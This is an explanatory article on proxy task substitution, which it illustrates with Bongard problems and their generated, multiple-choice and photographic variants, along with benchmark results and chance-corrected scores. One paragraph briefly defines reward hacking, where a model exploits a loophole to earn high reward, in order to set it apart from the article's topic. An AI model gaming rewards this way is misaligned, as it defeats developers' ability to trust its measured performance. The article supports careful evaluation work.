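# Proxy Task Substitution: Solving Generated Variants Instead of the Original Problem

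## Bongard problems and what it means to swap a test for a variant

A Bongard problem is a visual puzzle of twelve simple drawings, six on the left and six on the right. The drawings on the left share some property that the drawings on the right lack, and the solver has to say what it is. The Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard published the first hundred of these puzzles in 1967, in an appendix to a book on pattern recognition. AI researchers have used them ever since to test whether a machine can form a new concept from a few examples.

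Bongard problem No. 6 is one of the easy ones. Every box on the left holds a triangle and every box on the right holds a quadrilateral, so the answer is "triangles against quadrilaterals". Foundalis, whose 2006 dissertation describes a program for solving such puzzles, requires only a description that fits every box on the left and no box on the right.

No. 19 is harder. The shapes on the left have a horizontal "neck" and the shapes on the right have a vertical one. Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026) use it in *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* as an example of a concept the solver has probably never met. The solver has to notice that each shape has a narrow part, suspect that it matters, and compare its direction across twelve drawings. The puzzle has no captions, and the answer is a sentence in ordinary language.

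Researchers have since built many easier or machine-made versions of these puzzles. Proxy task substitution is the mistake of treating a good score on one of those versions as progress on Bongard's hundred when nobody has shown that it is. The same mistake can happen with any test, including tests of whether an AI system behaves as its developers intend.

### Why Bongard made the problems by hand

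Bongard wanted to automate visual perception. According to Foundalis, he used only flat, static, black-and-white figures because the computers available to him could handle little more. He meant these figures to show where the pattern recognition methods of the 1960s failed.

*A glimpse at the metaphysics of Bongard problems* (Linhares, 2000) explains why a typical classifier of the time could not separate all possible drawings with a horizontal neck from all those with a vertical one. Such a classifier turned each picture into a list of numbers, treated the list as a point in a space of many dimensions, and looked for a flat boundary with one class on each side. The points for the two kinds of drawing are so thoroughly mixed that no flat boundary separates them. The perceptron, an early kind of neural network, had much the same trouble.

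Hand-drawing also let Bongard choose examples that would convey an idea. Depeweg, Rothkopf and Jäkel (2018), in *Solving Bongard Problems with a Visual Language and Pragmatic Reasoning*, describe the puzzles as acts of communication. In no. 71, the left side shows figures inside figures inside figures, and Bongard varied the shapes and their number to rule out narrower rules that would otherwise fit. In no. 21, where the rule is that a small figure is present, one box contains only small figures. Without that box, a solver might reasonably think that a large figure has to be there too. The twelve drawings are therefore not a random sample of the concept, and standard statistical reasoning about samples does not apply to them.

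The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gave the puzzles their name and made them famous, presenting several of them in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). Foundalis reports that the appendix to Bongard's book impressed Hofstadter more than the book itself. Hofstadter wrote 56 more problems and Foundalis added 44, bringing the collection to 200. Hofstadter thought that the skill of solving them was close to the core of pure intelligence. Probably the best short reason to take that view seriously is one David Chapman gives on the website Meaningness, that there is no stated limit on what kind of rule a problem may have.

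Later researchers valued the same openness. In *Perception and Simulation During Concept Learning*, Weitnauer, Goldstone and Ritter (2023) point out that a solver often needs a description that was not part of their first impression of the scene. They compare this with John Snow's work on the 1854 London cholera outbreak. Snow had to think of grouping Londoners by their water pump before he could see the pattern.

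A fixed list of features, however long, will not work either, because the same marks need different descriptions in different problems. In Linhares's example, a triangle is one object in no. 6, but in nos. 85 and 91 the solver has to see it as three separate line segments. A program that decides what is in each box before looking at the other eleven will therefore fail on at least one problem in the collection.

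### What such a test measures

Bongard problems are a form of few-shot concept learning, which means learning a new concept from one or a few examples. Weitnauer and colleagues observe that when machine systems can do this, it is usually because their design restricts the hypotheses they can form. But nobody can specify the right restriction for Bongard's collection in advance.

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. A training set is the material a system learns from. A hidden test set consists of problems that the organisers keep from developers so that nobody can prepare a system for them. Bongard's hundred problems have no training set beyond the twelve drawings in each problem, and they are public, with solutions printed in his book.

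The twelve drawings in a Bongard problem matter as a test of an ability. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Linhares argues that Bongard's puzzles are more interesting than most toy worlds because solving them requires perception and reasoning to work together. The argument is persuasive about how people solve the puzzles, but it leaves open whether a machine solves them in the same way.

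Benchmarks in general have this weakness. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* lists two common causes. AI systems exploit accidental features of the test items that give away the answer, known as shortcuts. And most studies report accuracy on a single benchmark without checking whether it holds up on rephrased problems or other tests of the same ability.

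### The five parts of a test

A test has at least five parts that someone can change: the problems, the form of the answer, the preparation allowed, the scoring and the conditions. Changing any one of them can make Bongard's puzzles much easier, sometimes without altering the drawings.

A researcher can replace the drawings in a Bongard problem with new ones, or keep the drawings and change what the machine receives. RF4, a program by Kazumi Saito and Ryohei Nakano, did the latter. Its users described each box in symbols, listing triangles, circles and line segments with their coordinates and textures. If Linhares is right that deciding what counts as an object is a large part of the difficulty, people had already done that part before the program started.

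A variant may change the form of the answer by accepting a choice among options, where the original requires a rule in words. Maksimov (1975) observed that this changes the task in *A System for Teaching the Classification of Geometric Patterns*, while discussing a program by Thomas Evans that solved geometric analogies from intelligence tests by picking one of five pictures. With five candidates, any line of reasoning that singles out the correct picture is enough. A solver who has to produce the rule must search a huge space of possible rules for the one that people would consider natural.

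Linhares imagines a sonar operator who faces no. 64, a problem with ovals, crosses and small circles that most people find difficult. The operator sees the ovals as submarines, the crosses as mines and the circles as whales, and notices at once that the submarines on one side head for the mines and those on the other side for the whales. The answer is correct, but the operator already knows from years at a sonar screen the feature that other solvers must invent. Bongard mostly avoided problems that reward special knowledge. According to the On-Line Encyclopedia of Bongard Problems, in *BP100 The letter A vs. the letter Б*, the last of the hundred is the only one that refers to human culture, though Linhares would add no. 52, which is easy for people who learned in infancy to follow arrows. A machine can gain the same advantage as the sonar operator on a far larger scale if its developers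 train it on enough material of the right kind.

Depeweg and colleagues measured ordinary features of the drawings, such as position, area and perimeter, and gave them to a decision tree, which sorts items through a series of yes-or-no thresholds. The tree separated the two sides of no. 71 without error, but it relied on small accidental differences in perimeter and learned nothing about figures inside figures. It would get full marks for separating the twelve drawings but none for finding the concept. In Langenfeld and colleagues' study, two people judged each rule, and it counted only if both found it correct. Scoring requires some judgement because a problem may have more than one rule that properly separates its sides.

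The **conditions** of a test include the time allowed, the number of attempts, the tools available and the order of presentation. Order affected performance in physical Bongard problems, a type that Weitnauer and colleagues devised around objects that fall, roll or balance. Solvers did better when similar scenes from opposite sides were next to each other than when the similar neighbours came from the same side. Bongard also used order, placing no. 71 directly after no. 70, a problem about branching twigs that relies on the same idea of one level against two. Langenfeld and colleagues made use of this order by giving their system the correct rules of the three preceding problems for some of its attempts. A person working through the book would have those rules only after solving the problems or looking them up.

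### Swapped tests and swapped claims

Changing one of the five parts produces a variant of the original test. It is a generated variant if a program, a model or a rule for altering the test produced it. Proxy task substitution happens when someone treats success on the variant as success on the original without showing that it carries over.

Building a variant is ordinary research practice, and often the only way to start. The problem arises when someone treats success on the variant as success on the original test, and that person may not be the one who built the variant. Evans's analogy program, for example, worked from hand-prepared descriptions of pictures, but Foundalis notes a widespread belief that it examined the pictures themselves. Anyone who credited the program with seeing made this mistake, regardless of what Evans had said.

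Kharagorgiev (2018), by contrast, simplified the problem openly in *Solving Bongard Problems With Deep Learning*. Kharagorgiev wanted a neural network to solve the puzzles but had no clear idea how to make it state a rule in words, and so gave it the smaller task of assigning two of the twelve drawings to a side after seeing the other ten with their sides marked. The post explains this change before giving any results, presents the full problem as a later goal, and concludes that the method is useful "at least in simplified classification form". Repeating only the title would overstate Kharagorgiev's claim.

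Contamination is a different problem, in which the test items themselves were in the system's training data. *Line Goes Up?* (2025), a critique of benchmarks for language models, describes how the items of many benchmarks end up in training data soon after publication. Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* reported OpenAI's acknowledgement that GPT-4 had trained on portions of two benchmarks, BIG-bench and DROP. A contaminated test is still the right test, but its results are unreliable because the system trained on the items. Proxy task substitution can leave a claim unsupported even when the system has seen none of the test items. A hidden test set protects only against contamination, since keeping generated variants secret does not turn them into the original problem.

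Bongard's hundred problems have been in print for more than half a century, so contamination is an obvious concern. Langenfeld and colleagues tested for it by swapping the two sides of each problem. They gave the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet the correct rule and asked it to sort held-out drawings. Its accuracy was 83.5% on the original problems and 83.8% on the swapped ones. They cautiously conclude that memorization does not fully explain the model's performance. The check is more informative about sorting than about finding the rule, because the model was given the rule both times, and a remembered solution would help most when the model has to find the rule itself.

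Reward hacking can also look superficially similar to proxy task substitution. NIST, the US standards institute, uses "reward hacking" for models that, during training, converge on unintended solutions that earn a high reward, which means the system exploits a loophole in the task. Proxy task substitution can happen without any misbehaviour by the system, because people pick the easier task or read too much into the result.

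The literature does not seem to have a settled name for the swap, and "proxy task substitution" is mainly a descriptive label. Foundalis comes closest to describing it, in a discussion of early AI research on small artificial domains. Researchers stripped a real problem of its details, solved what was left, and announced that "the problem has been solved in its abstract form", with only the details still to add. Programs that reasoned about toy blocks on a simulated tabletop are the standard example. Foundalis argues that the difficulty of the real problem lay in the missing details, and that nobody could recover the problem by adding them back piece by piece. This goes further than the definition above, under which a solution to the variant might also work on the original, but someone has to check.

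### Putting two tests on one scale

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that progress in AI needs a way to define and evaluate intelligence that allows comparisons between two systems, and between systems and people. Raw percentages are a poor basis for comparing a test with its variant, because guessing may work better on one than on the other. In Bongard-LOGO, a large machine-generated set of Bongard-style problems, the solver chooses between two sides, and NVIDIA gives the chance level as 50%. In the original Bongard problems, the solver has to state the rule that separates the sides, and hardly anyone will guess a rule like "horizontal neck against vertical neck" by luck.

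A simple correction deals with this. Suppose that a system really solves a share *k* of the problems and guesses blindly on the others, and that a guess succeeds with probability *c*. Its score will then be *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*. Solving for *k* gives the chance-corrected score:

(score − chance) / (1 − chance)

Suppose a program sorts drawings correctly in 80% of problems and states the right rule in 35%. Corrected for guessing, its sorting score is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. The chance of guessing the rule is practically zero, so that score stays at 0.35. The difference, 0.25, is the transfer gap between the variant and the original. Without the correction, the gap would be 0.45, and much of that would come from guessing.

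The corrected score depends on how the task sets the chance level. In Kharagorgiev's task, the program is given that its two unmarked drawings come from opposite sides, so a single guess places both, and chance is 50%. If it had to place each drawing separately and get both right, chance would be 25%, and the same 80% would become 0.73. The formula also assumes that a system without the answer guesses at random, but the decision tree on no. 71 used a difference in perimeter that happened to work. Correcting for chance does not remove that kind of success from a score.

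## Changing the answer: from stating a rule to sorting or choosing

Solvers of the problems in Bongard's book have to put every rule into words, but most later tests require less. *RuleForge* (Xu, Wang and Zheng, 2026) compares Bongard's original hundred problems with three newer collections (Bongard-LOGO, Bongard-HOI and Bongard-OpenWorld), in which the solver only sorts new images into one group or the other. These collections changed the pictures as well as the answer, so nobody can tell from their scores how much easier the new answer made the task. A few studies are much more informative because they changed the answer but kept Bongard's drawings.

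### Programs that had to give a rule

The early programs produced rules, but their builders made the task easier in other ways. Depeweg and colleagues report that RF4, whose users described each box in symbols, solved 41 of Bongard's 100 problems. They estimate that Phaeaco, the program in Foundalis's dissertation, reliably solves only about 10, but it took the images themselves as input. Kharagorgiev credits Phaeaco with solving 15 from a larger collection and notes that it was often faster than people. Phaeaco could also express fewer kinds of rule than RF4, so the difference in input does not fully explain the difference in scores.

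Depeweg and colleagues gave their own program clean, high-resolution drawings. Hand-coded functions picked out each figure, recognised circles, triangles and rectangles, and measured properties such as size, position and elongation. The program combined these into sentences of a formal language, such as "there is a triangle", and searched for short sentences that were true of every drawing on one side and of none on the other. It discarded any sentence that mentioned something absent from the drawings, because Bongard would presumably have drawn a circle somewhere if circles mattered. On no. 6, it identified the left-hand figures as triangles. Its language had no word for quadrilaterals, so it described the right-hand figures as having more corners, an answer the researchers accepted.

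They tried the program on 39 of Bongard's hundred problems, leaving out those with overlapping figures, those that need outside knowledge, and those whose answers their language could not express. All three authors judged 35 of the 39 (90%) to be solved. They say the program cannot solve the other 61, so its score on the full hundred is 35.

### A sorter that gives no rule

Kharagorgiev had a program sort two drawings after seeing the other ten, instead of stating the rule. The program needed a neural network that could recognise simple shapes, but only a few hundred Bongard-style drawings existed, far too few to train one. Kharagorgiev therefore generated a million images, each with one shape from 24 classes at a random position, size and angle. A small convolutional network, which scans an image for local patterns, learned to name the shapes with 84.8% accuracy.

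The solver ignores those names and uses the 1,050 pattern detectors in the network's later layers. For each drawing, it records a 1 for every detector that responds strongly anywhere in the picture and a 0 for every other one. Each drawing becomes a list of yes-or-no features, and the shape's position in the box no longer matters.

The program then uses a single feature as the rule. It takes five drawings from each side and looks for features that have one value on all five left-hand drawings and the other value on all five right-hand ones. In no. 6, six features passed this test. The two remaining drawings are unlabeled but known to come from opposite sides, so the program drops any feature that has the same value for both. In no. 6, this left only feature 731, which sorted both drawings correctly. If no feature remains, the program gives no answer.

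That last check matters a lot, because ten drawings are very few for choosing among a thousand features. If every feature were a coin flip for each drawing, the ten flips could come out in 1,024 ways, two of which separate the sides perfectly. About two of 1,050 features would then do so by luck in every problem. Real features are not independent coin flips, and the program would have answered far more often if they were. But some features that fit the ten drawings will fit them by accident. In no. 62, two features passed every check, and both sorted the remaining drawings the wrong way round.

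Kharagorgiev ran the program on 232 problems by Bongard and later authors. It answered 47 and got 41 right. The post describes this as solving 20% of the problems with 87% accuracy, but 41 out of 232 is 18%, and the 87% covers only the problems the program answered. A guess has an even chance of being right here, so the six wrong answers suggest that about six of the right ones were lucky. Excluding those would leave 35 problems, or 15%. It is unclear how many of them are from Bongard's own hundred, because the post's breakdown by author does not add up to 47.

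None of this produces anything a person could compare with Bongard's solution. Feature 731 may respond to something about triangles, or to an accident of these twelve drawings. Kharagorgiev knew this and suggested ways to recover an explanation, such as highlighting the pixels behind each decision. The post also supports the approach by quoting Bongard, who thought learning was mostly a matter of finding a good set of features, after which the rule would come almost by itself. That is a fair defence of the method in general, but a weaker one for a fixed list of 1,050 features, given Linhares's point that the same marks need different descriptions in different problems.

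Later work confirms that sorting needs no stated rule. In *Intuition Vectors from Pretrained Representations Steer Diffusion-Based Reasoning*, Haim and McNamee (2026) used an image network that had learned from pictures without captions, and they did not train it further. The network turns each image into a list of numbers. They averaged the lists for six images on each side and assigned every new image to the side with the nearer average. This sorted 64.2% of images correctly in Bongard-LOGO and 58.2% in Bongard-OpenWorld, where chance is 50%. Raw pixels and untrained networks stayed close to chance. The network's scores are modest, at 0.28 and 0.16 after correction for guessing.

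### The same drawings with five kinds of answer

*Bongard in Wonderland* (Wüst, Woydt et al., 2025) tested eight vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, on the original hundred Bongard problems. In the open form of the task, a model saw all twelve drawings in one picture and had to state a rule for each side. OpenAI's GPT-4o marked the answers against Bongard's own. Two experts also marked 696 of the answers, and GPT-4o agreed with them 91% of the time, so a difference of a few problems between two models means little.

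The researchers then changed the kind of answer the model had to give. In two versions, it had to choose the correct pair of rules from a list of either all 100 of Bongard's solutions or only 10. In another, it proposed twenty rules and got credit if Bongard's was among them. In the last, the researchers told the model what distinguished the two sides, and it had to assign each of the twelve drawings to the correct side. The table gives the number of problems solved by four of the models.

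| Task | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Qwen2VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the rule | 43 | 31 | 25 | 14 |
| Choose from 100 rules | 57 | 37 | 23 | 11 |
| Choose from 10 rules | 91 | 80 | 68 | 66 |
| Include the rule among 20 proposals | 72 | 52 | 53 | 41 |
| Sort all twelve drawings, with the concepts given | 24 | 22 | 24 | 20 |

OpenAI's o1, the strongest of the eight models at stating rules, thus scored from 24 to 91 on the same set of drawings. Reporting the 91 as its score on Bongard problems would more than double its result on the original task.

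Blind guessing explains very little of that rise, though it succeeds once in a hundred tries with the long list and once in ten with the short one. Corrected for chance, o1 scores about 0.43 for stating the rule, 0.57 for choosing from 100 options and 0.90 for choosing from 10. The correction reduces the transfer gap between the short list and the original task from 0.48 to 0.47.

Elimination may explain much more. The correct rule was on the long list too, yet GPT-4o and Qwen2VL did slightly worse with that list than with no list. Their scores jumped only when the researchers removed 90 wrong options. Suppose a solver never finds the rule but can rule out nine in ten wrong options, perhaps because they mention triangles and the drawings have none, and then guesses among the rest. It would be right about 10% of the time with 100 options and about 65% with 10, close to Qwen2VL's scores of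 11 and 66.

The match does not prove that Qwen2VL works this way, and Qwen2VL did state 14 rules without a list. To reach o1's score of 57 on the long list, the imaginary solver would have to rule out almost 99% of the wrong options, and it would then score about 95 on the short list. Ruling out that many wrong options is hard to distinguish from recognising the right one. The chance correction cannot separate the two either, because it allows only for blind guessing.

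o1 probably got No. 16 right by elimination. The spirals on one side turn clockwise and those on the other turn counterclockwise. o1 failed to state this rule in three attempts but picked it from the list of 100 every time. When the researchers asked which way each spiral turned, it got six of the twelve right, which is chance level. It could have picked the correct rule just by recognizing that the drawings contain spirals, because most of the rules on the list are about other things. Wüst and colleagues also caution that the higher scores do "not conclusively demonstrate conceptual understanding".

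The difficulty of a multiple-choice version therefore depends heavily on its wrong options. For their generated problems, Xu and colleagues had a language model write plausible wrong rules and then screened them against the pictures. That should make elimination harder, but it also introduces errors. They checked 1,000 test problems by hand and corrected 34 that had an ambiguous or invalid option.

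### Rules that a model can state but not apply

A model that can state a problem's rule may still fail at the other tasks. o1 stated the right rule in at least two of three attempts for 44 problems, but it sorted all twelve drawings correctly in only about 16 of those. Strict scoring accounts for some of this gap, because a model that sorts 90% of drawings correctly, with independent errors, would get all twelve right in only 28% of problems.

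On no. 18, where the shapes on the left narrow to form a neck, o1 stated the rule in all three attempts but sorted only half of the drawings correctly, which is the chance level. Strict scoring does not explain this result. On no. 8, where the shapes on one side sit at the right of their boxes and those on the other side sit at the left, seven of the eight models sorted every drawing correctly, but no model stated the rule in any attempt or picked it from the list of 100. Testing only sorting or only rule-stating would miss one of these failures.

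Wüst and colleagues suggest that the models infer a likely rule from the overall look of the drawings without checking it against each one. The mismatch remained when they showed GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the twelve drawings as separate images. Memory could also explain it, since a model that had read Bongard's solutions could produce the phrase about necks without seeing any, and the researchers accept that the problems may be in the training data. The side-swapping check by Langenfeld and colleagues does not rule this out because it tested only sorting.

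### How well people do

Wüst and colleagues also tested the open form of the task on 30 people recruited through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. They kept the results of 20 who finished all three sessions and made a serious attempt. Each person worked on nos. 2 to 100, since no. 1 served as the example. On average, they solved about 47 problems. The best five people averaged about 63, and the top score was 68.

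People and models solved different problems. o1 missed 31 problems that more than half of the participants solved, and solved 16 that most participants missed. On problems about spatial relations, people averaged 46% and o1 17%. On problems about a specific concept, people averaged 54% and o1 77%. None of the 20 people solved problem no. 4, which contrasts convex and concave shapes, but o1 solved it in two of three attempts. The researchers suspect that the models benefit from knowing geometrical concepts that many people have never learned, much as Linhares's sonar operator benefits from experience.

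The human average of 47 is also a fairly low standard. Participants could skip a problem at any time, and did so after an average of 49 seconds. In an earlier laboratory study by Depeweg and colleagues, university students could skip only after two minutes. The five students who worked on every problem averaged 42 out of 49, while the online participants averaged 20 on the first 49 problems. The time allowed and the choice of participants may therefore matter more than the difference between the models and the human average.

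### The highest published score

Langenfeld and colleagues returned to the original task in 2026 and tried to fix the weakness in applying rules. For each problem, their system has a language model propose twelve rules, then tests each rule by having the model write a short program that sorts the drawings. In no. 11, for example, the shapes are elongated on one side and compact on the other, and it is hard to guess how long a shape must be to count as elongated. The program leaves that threshold unset, and an automatic search finds the value that best separates the training drawings. If no program sorts at least 90% of those drawings correctly, the model goes back to reasoning in words.

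Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone stated 44 correct rules for nos. 2 to 100. With the added programs it stated 51, and GPT-4o rose from 24 to 31. The researchers conclude that their system is, as far as they know, the first to exceed average human accuracy. This claim is about the original task, and the numbers support it if the comparison is with the online participants, though the system is still well short of the best five people.

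The lead over the average is small, however, and the two studies marked answers differently. Wüst and colleagues asked for a rule for each side and compared both with Bongard's solution, while Langenfeld and colleagues' two raters judged a single rule that had to separate the sides. Across all one hundred problems, one rater accepted 56 of the system's rules and the other accepted 58, but they agreed on only 52. For no. 19, the system described shapes with "roughly balanced left and right sides" joined by horizontal segments. One rater took this as a description of the horizontal neck and the other did not, so the answer scored nothing.

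The system also had more help than a person gets. Besides the solutions to other problems, it had a library of programs that the researchers had generated for 59 of the hundred problems, and it used the closest match as an example. This help changes the preparation, but the answer is still a rule in words.

When the researchers supplied the rule and asked only for sorting, the added programs also raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy, from 83.5% to 86.5%. Corrected for chance, these scores are 0.67 and 0.73, compared with 0.44 and 0.52 for stating the rule. Finding the rule therefore appears to be a separate difficulty. In problem no. 75, which depends on whether a triangle lies on the inside of a curve, the system never proposed the right idea, although models did well on earlier problems about triangles and about concave shapes.

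Another advantage of using programs, which the score does not capture, is that anyone can read a program and see what it measures. When a model instead states a rule and sorts the drawings itself, its decisions may depend on something else entirely, as they seem to in no. 18.

As of late 2026, 51 appears to be the highest published score for stating the rules of Bongard's original hundred problems. The models that achieved it are several generations old, and there seems to be no published score for the newest ones. Xu and colleagues tested GPT-6-Sol, a much more recent OpenAI model, but on their own generated problems. *Bongard-RWR+* (2025) replaces the drawings with realistic images and reports scores for individual concepts. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% on triangles inside circles versus circles inside triangles, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% on polygons versus curved figures. These concepts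 are easy, and o1 had already stated both rules in every attempt on the original drawings. Current models may well score far above 51 on the original hundred, but results on realistic or generated images cannot establish that.

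## Replacing hand-made problems with a problem generator

Bongard's hundred problems are far too few to train a neural network. Kharagorgiev got around this by generating single shapes for training and keeping the hand-made problems for the test. In *BONGARD-LOGO* (2020), Nie, Yu and colleagues generated whole problems, citing the small size of Bongard's set.

The program produced 12,000 problems, with 9,300 used for training, 900 for adjusting settings and 1,800 for testing. In each problem, the solver sees six drawings that fit a concept and six that do not, then decides whether a new drawing fits. Replacing the hand-made problems with this collection therefore changes the problems themselves, the form of the answer and how the solver prepares.

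### How the program draws a problem

LOGO is a simple programming language in which commands steer a cursor, called the "turtle", that draws as it moves. Nie and colleagues build each shape from a handful of commands, each of which draws a line or an arc. Each command takes the stroke's style, length and angle as arguments. A stroke can be plain, zigzag or a chain of small triangles, circles or squares. Length and angle are numbers from 0 to 1, so "line(zigzag, 0.500, 0.500)" draws a zigzag line with both values in the middle of their range.

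In 3,600 of the problems, the concept is a free-form shape drawn with a random sequence of two to nine strokes. All the positive drawings in a problem follow the same sequence. To make similar-looking negative drawings, the program alters a stroke command, for example by turning a straight line into a zigzag.

Another 4,000 problems use 627 human-designed shape categories. The concept in each problem is one category or a pair, such as a fan and a trapezoid. Stroke style doesn't matter in these problems, so a trapezoid made of little circles still counts as a trapezoid.

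The remaining 4,400 problems concern 25 abstract attributes, such as "convex", "symmetric" and "necked", alone or in combination. The program makes 20 different problems for each attribute or combination.

In this design, as in Bongard's puzzles, the right description of a drawing depends on the other drawings in the same problem. For example, the same shape has four straight lines in one problem and six in another, because a line that crosses another counts as one line in the first problem and as two in the second. Likewise, a zigzag may be the feature to recognize in a free-form problem but irrelevant in a problem about convexity.

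Nie and colleagues concede that people cannot precisely name the shapes in the free-form problems, though they easily recognise them when they see them again. These problems, three in ten of the total, would thus make poor Bongard problems in the original sense, because the solver would have to describe the shape stroke by stroke instead of stating a rule.

### Concepts that can never occur

Nie and colleagues state that the size, orientation and position of a shape never define a concept in their collection, and neither does the distance between two shapes. The program varies these properties freely, and the solver has to ignore them.

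Bongard's own problems often depend on them. Bongard-LOGO cannot produce no. 8 (shapes at the right of their boxes on one side and at the left on the other), no. 21 (whether a small figure is present) or no. 36 (which of two shapes is on top). Because "necked" is one of the 25 attributes, the program can produce something like no. 18, which is about whether a shape has a neck, but not no. 19, which is about which way the neck points.

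These omissions affect a good part of the original test. *Bongard-RWR+* sorted 49 concepts from Bongard-style drawings into nine groups, and three of those groups were size, position and rotation.

Training on such a collection could even make a system worse at original problem no. 19. Nie and colleagues say that their problems require perception that is unaffected by rotation and scale. But a system whose perception was completely unaffected by rotation would represent a horizontal neck and a vertical neck identically, so it could not separate the two sides of no. 19.

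### From failure in 2020 to high scores in 2024

Nie and colleagues tested eight learning methods and reported failure. Most of the methods were forms of meta-learning, in which a network practises on many small problems so that it can learn the next one quickly. They also tested twelve people, whom they divided by how much time they spent on the instructions and the tasks. The six who followed the instructions carefully were right 99.3% of the time on basic shapes, compared with 73.3% for the best network. Corrected for guessing, the scores were 0.99 and 0.47. Nie and colleagues concluded that the networks lacked core properties of human cognition. By reporting this failure, they avoided presenting a variant as the original. They also warned that their collection might push researchers towards highly customised methods of little general use.

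The gap has since narrowed considerably. Raghuraman, Harley and Guibas (2023), in *Support-Set Context Matters for Bongard Problems*, reached an average of 75.3% with SVM-Mimic. Song and Yuan (2024), in *Triple-CFN*, scored much higher with larger networks. The 95.3% in the first column of their table is accuracy on the training problems. The same system's four test scores average about 89%.

The table gives test accuracy in percent. The third set of problems combines familiar attributes in new ways, and the fourth uses an attribute missing from training. The table gives a single human score for these two sets because Nie and colleagues did not separate them.

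| | Free-form shapes | Basic shapes | New combinations | New attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best network of 2020 on each set | 66.3 | 73.3 | 63.9 | 65.4 |
| SVM-Mimic | 73.3 | 84.3 | 69.4 | 74.2 |
| Ordinary image network (Song and Yuan) | 88.1 | 97.9 | 76.0 | 75.8 |
| Best version of Triple-CFN | 94.3 | 99.8 | 81.3 | 82.0 |
| People who skimmed the instructions | 88.0 | 90.0 | 71.0 | 71.0 |
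| People who followed the instructions | 92.1 | 99.3 | 90.7 | 90.7 |

Triple-CFN scores slightly higher than the careful group on the first two sets and about nine points lower on the abstract ones. Most of the rise did not require special reasoning components, since the standard image network in the third row already averages 84%. Song and Yuan trained that network to represent drawings of the same concept similarly and other drawings differently.

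The "new attribute", "has eight straight lines", is also similar to attributes in the training problems, which include other numbers of straight lines. Nie and colleagues chose it because it should take very little extrapolation.

Song and Yuan got their best scores with augmentation, making extra training material by rotating the drawings in quarter turns and flipping them. They note that this leaves the concepts intact, which is true in Bongard-LOGO because orientation and position never matter there. The same method would teach a network wrong answers to some of Bongard's original problems, since a left-right flip would turn one side of no. 8 into the other, and a quarter turn would do the same to no. 19.

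Song and Yuan report Triple-CFN's results on Bongard-LOGO by name and compare them only with other results on that dataset. They did not test the model on Bongard's own problems. A reader who shortened their result to "89% on Bongard problems" would be treating the two sets of problems as the same, which Song and Yuan do not do.

### The same networks on Bongard's drawings

Raghuraman and colleagues tested networks trained on Bongard-LOGO on about 200 of the hand-made problems by Bongard and later authors, with no further training. This is a much better comparison than most because the networks still had to sort drawings into two sides, so a change in the form of the answer cannot explain any difference in performance.

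A network turns each picture into a list of numbers, which earlier methods used unchanged. Raghuraman and colleagues' main idea was to adjust the lists to each problem first. They subtracted each number's average over the problem's example pictures and divided the result by the number's spread, a step they call standardisation. If every picture in a problem contains a laptop, the subtraction cancels the laptop's effect on the numbers, so the differences between the two sides stand out.

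They then tried several ways to sort a new picture into one of the two groups. One used the picture's nearest neighbours among the examples, and another chose the group with the nearer average. A third used the boundary with the widest margin between the groups and sorted the picture by which side it fell on. SVM-Mimic is a further network, trained on thousands of problems to predict that boundary from incomplete examples.

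| Sorting method | Bongard-LOGO (%) | Hand-made problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 64.4 | 56.8 |
| Nearest neighbours, standardised | 74.2 | 58.1 |
| Nearer average | 67.1 | 57.5 |
| Nearer average, standardised | 73.0 | 57.8 |
| Widest margin | 69.2 | 60.1 |
| Widest margin, standardised | 74.0 | 61.3 |
| SVM-Mimic | 75.3 | 60.8 |

Chance is 50% in both columns, so SVM-Mimic's chance-corrected score is (0.753 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.51 on the generated problems and (0.608 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.22 on the hand-made ones. The transfer gap is 0.29, and about 43% of the above-chance accuracy carries over to the hand-made problems.

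Improvements carried over to the hand-made problems even less well than scores did. Standardisation added 9.8 points to the nearest-neighbour method on Bongard-LOGO but only 1.3 on the hand-made problems. The gains were 5.9 and 0.3 points for the nearer-average method, and 4.8 and 1.2 for the widest-margin method. Between a twentieth and a quarter of each gain carried over, and the 0.3-point gain is within the variation between training runs. SVM-Mimic's extra practice added another 1.3 points on Bongard-LOGO and nothing on the hand-made problems. A researcher who used the generated problems to decide what to work on would have put most of their effort into changes that hardly help with the original problems.

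Other differences besides the concepts probably contributed. The networks had trained on thousands of problems from the Bongard-LOGO program and on none of the hand-made kind. They also had five examples per side instead of Bongard-LOGO's six, because a hand-made problem has only six drawings per side and Raghuraman and colleagues had to set aside one from each side as the question. One could separate these causes by comparing results on originals that the generator could have produced, such as no. 18, with results on those it could not, such as no. 19.

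Their summary calls 60.8% on the original problem set "strong performance", which is generous for a score only a fifth of the way from guessing to perfect. They are more careful elsewhere, saying that their learned method may not work on new kinds of problem that have no training set, and they give this as the reason it brought no improvement here. Their test provides the only figure for the transfer gap.

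The two tests may not rank systems in the same order. Raghuraman and colleagues also gave Bongard-LOGO to GPT-4o, which scored 65.0%, ten points below SVM-Mimic. But GPT-4o can state the rules for some of Bongard's problems, which SVM-Mimic has no means of doing.

### Photographs instead of drawings

Two later collections replaced the drawings with photographs. *Bongard-HOI* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) contains problems about people doing things with objects. The pictures on one side might all show a person riding a bicycle, while those on the other side show people doing something else with bicycles. Jiang and colleagues chose these "hard negatives" so that a program couldn't pass just by recognising bicycles.

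The best few-shot learning method tested scored 55.8%, where chance is 50%. A program specialised in detecting such actions scored only 62.5%, even though it had trained on every action in the test. People recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk averaged 91.4%. That average excludes the 2.5% of problems that all three testers failed, but including them would lower it only to about 89%.

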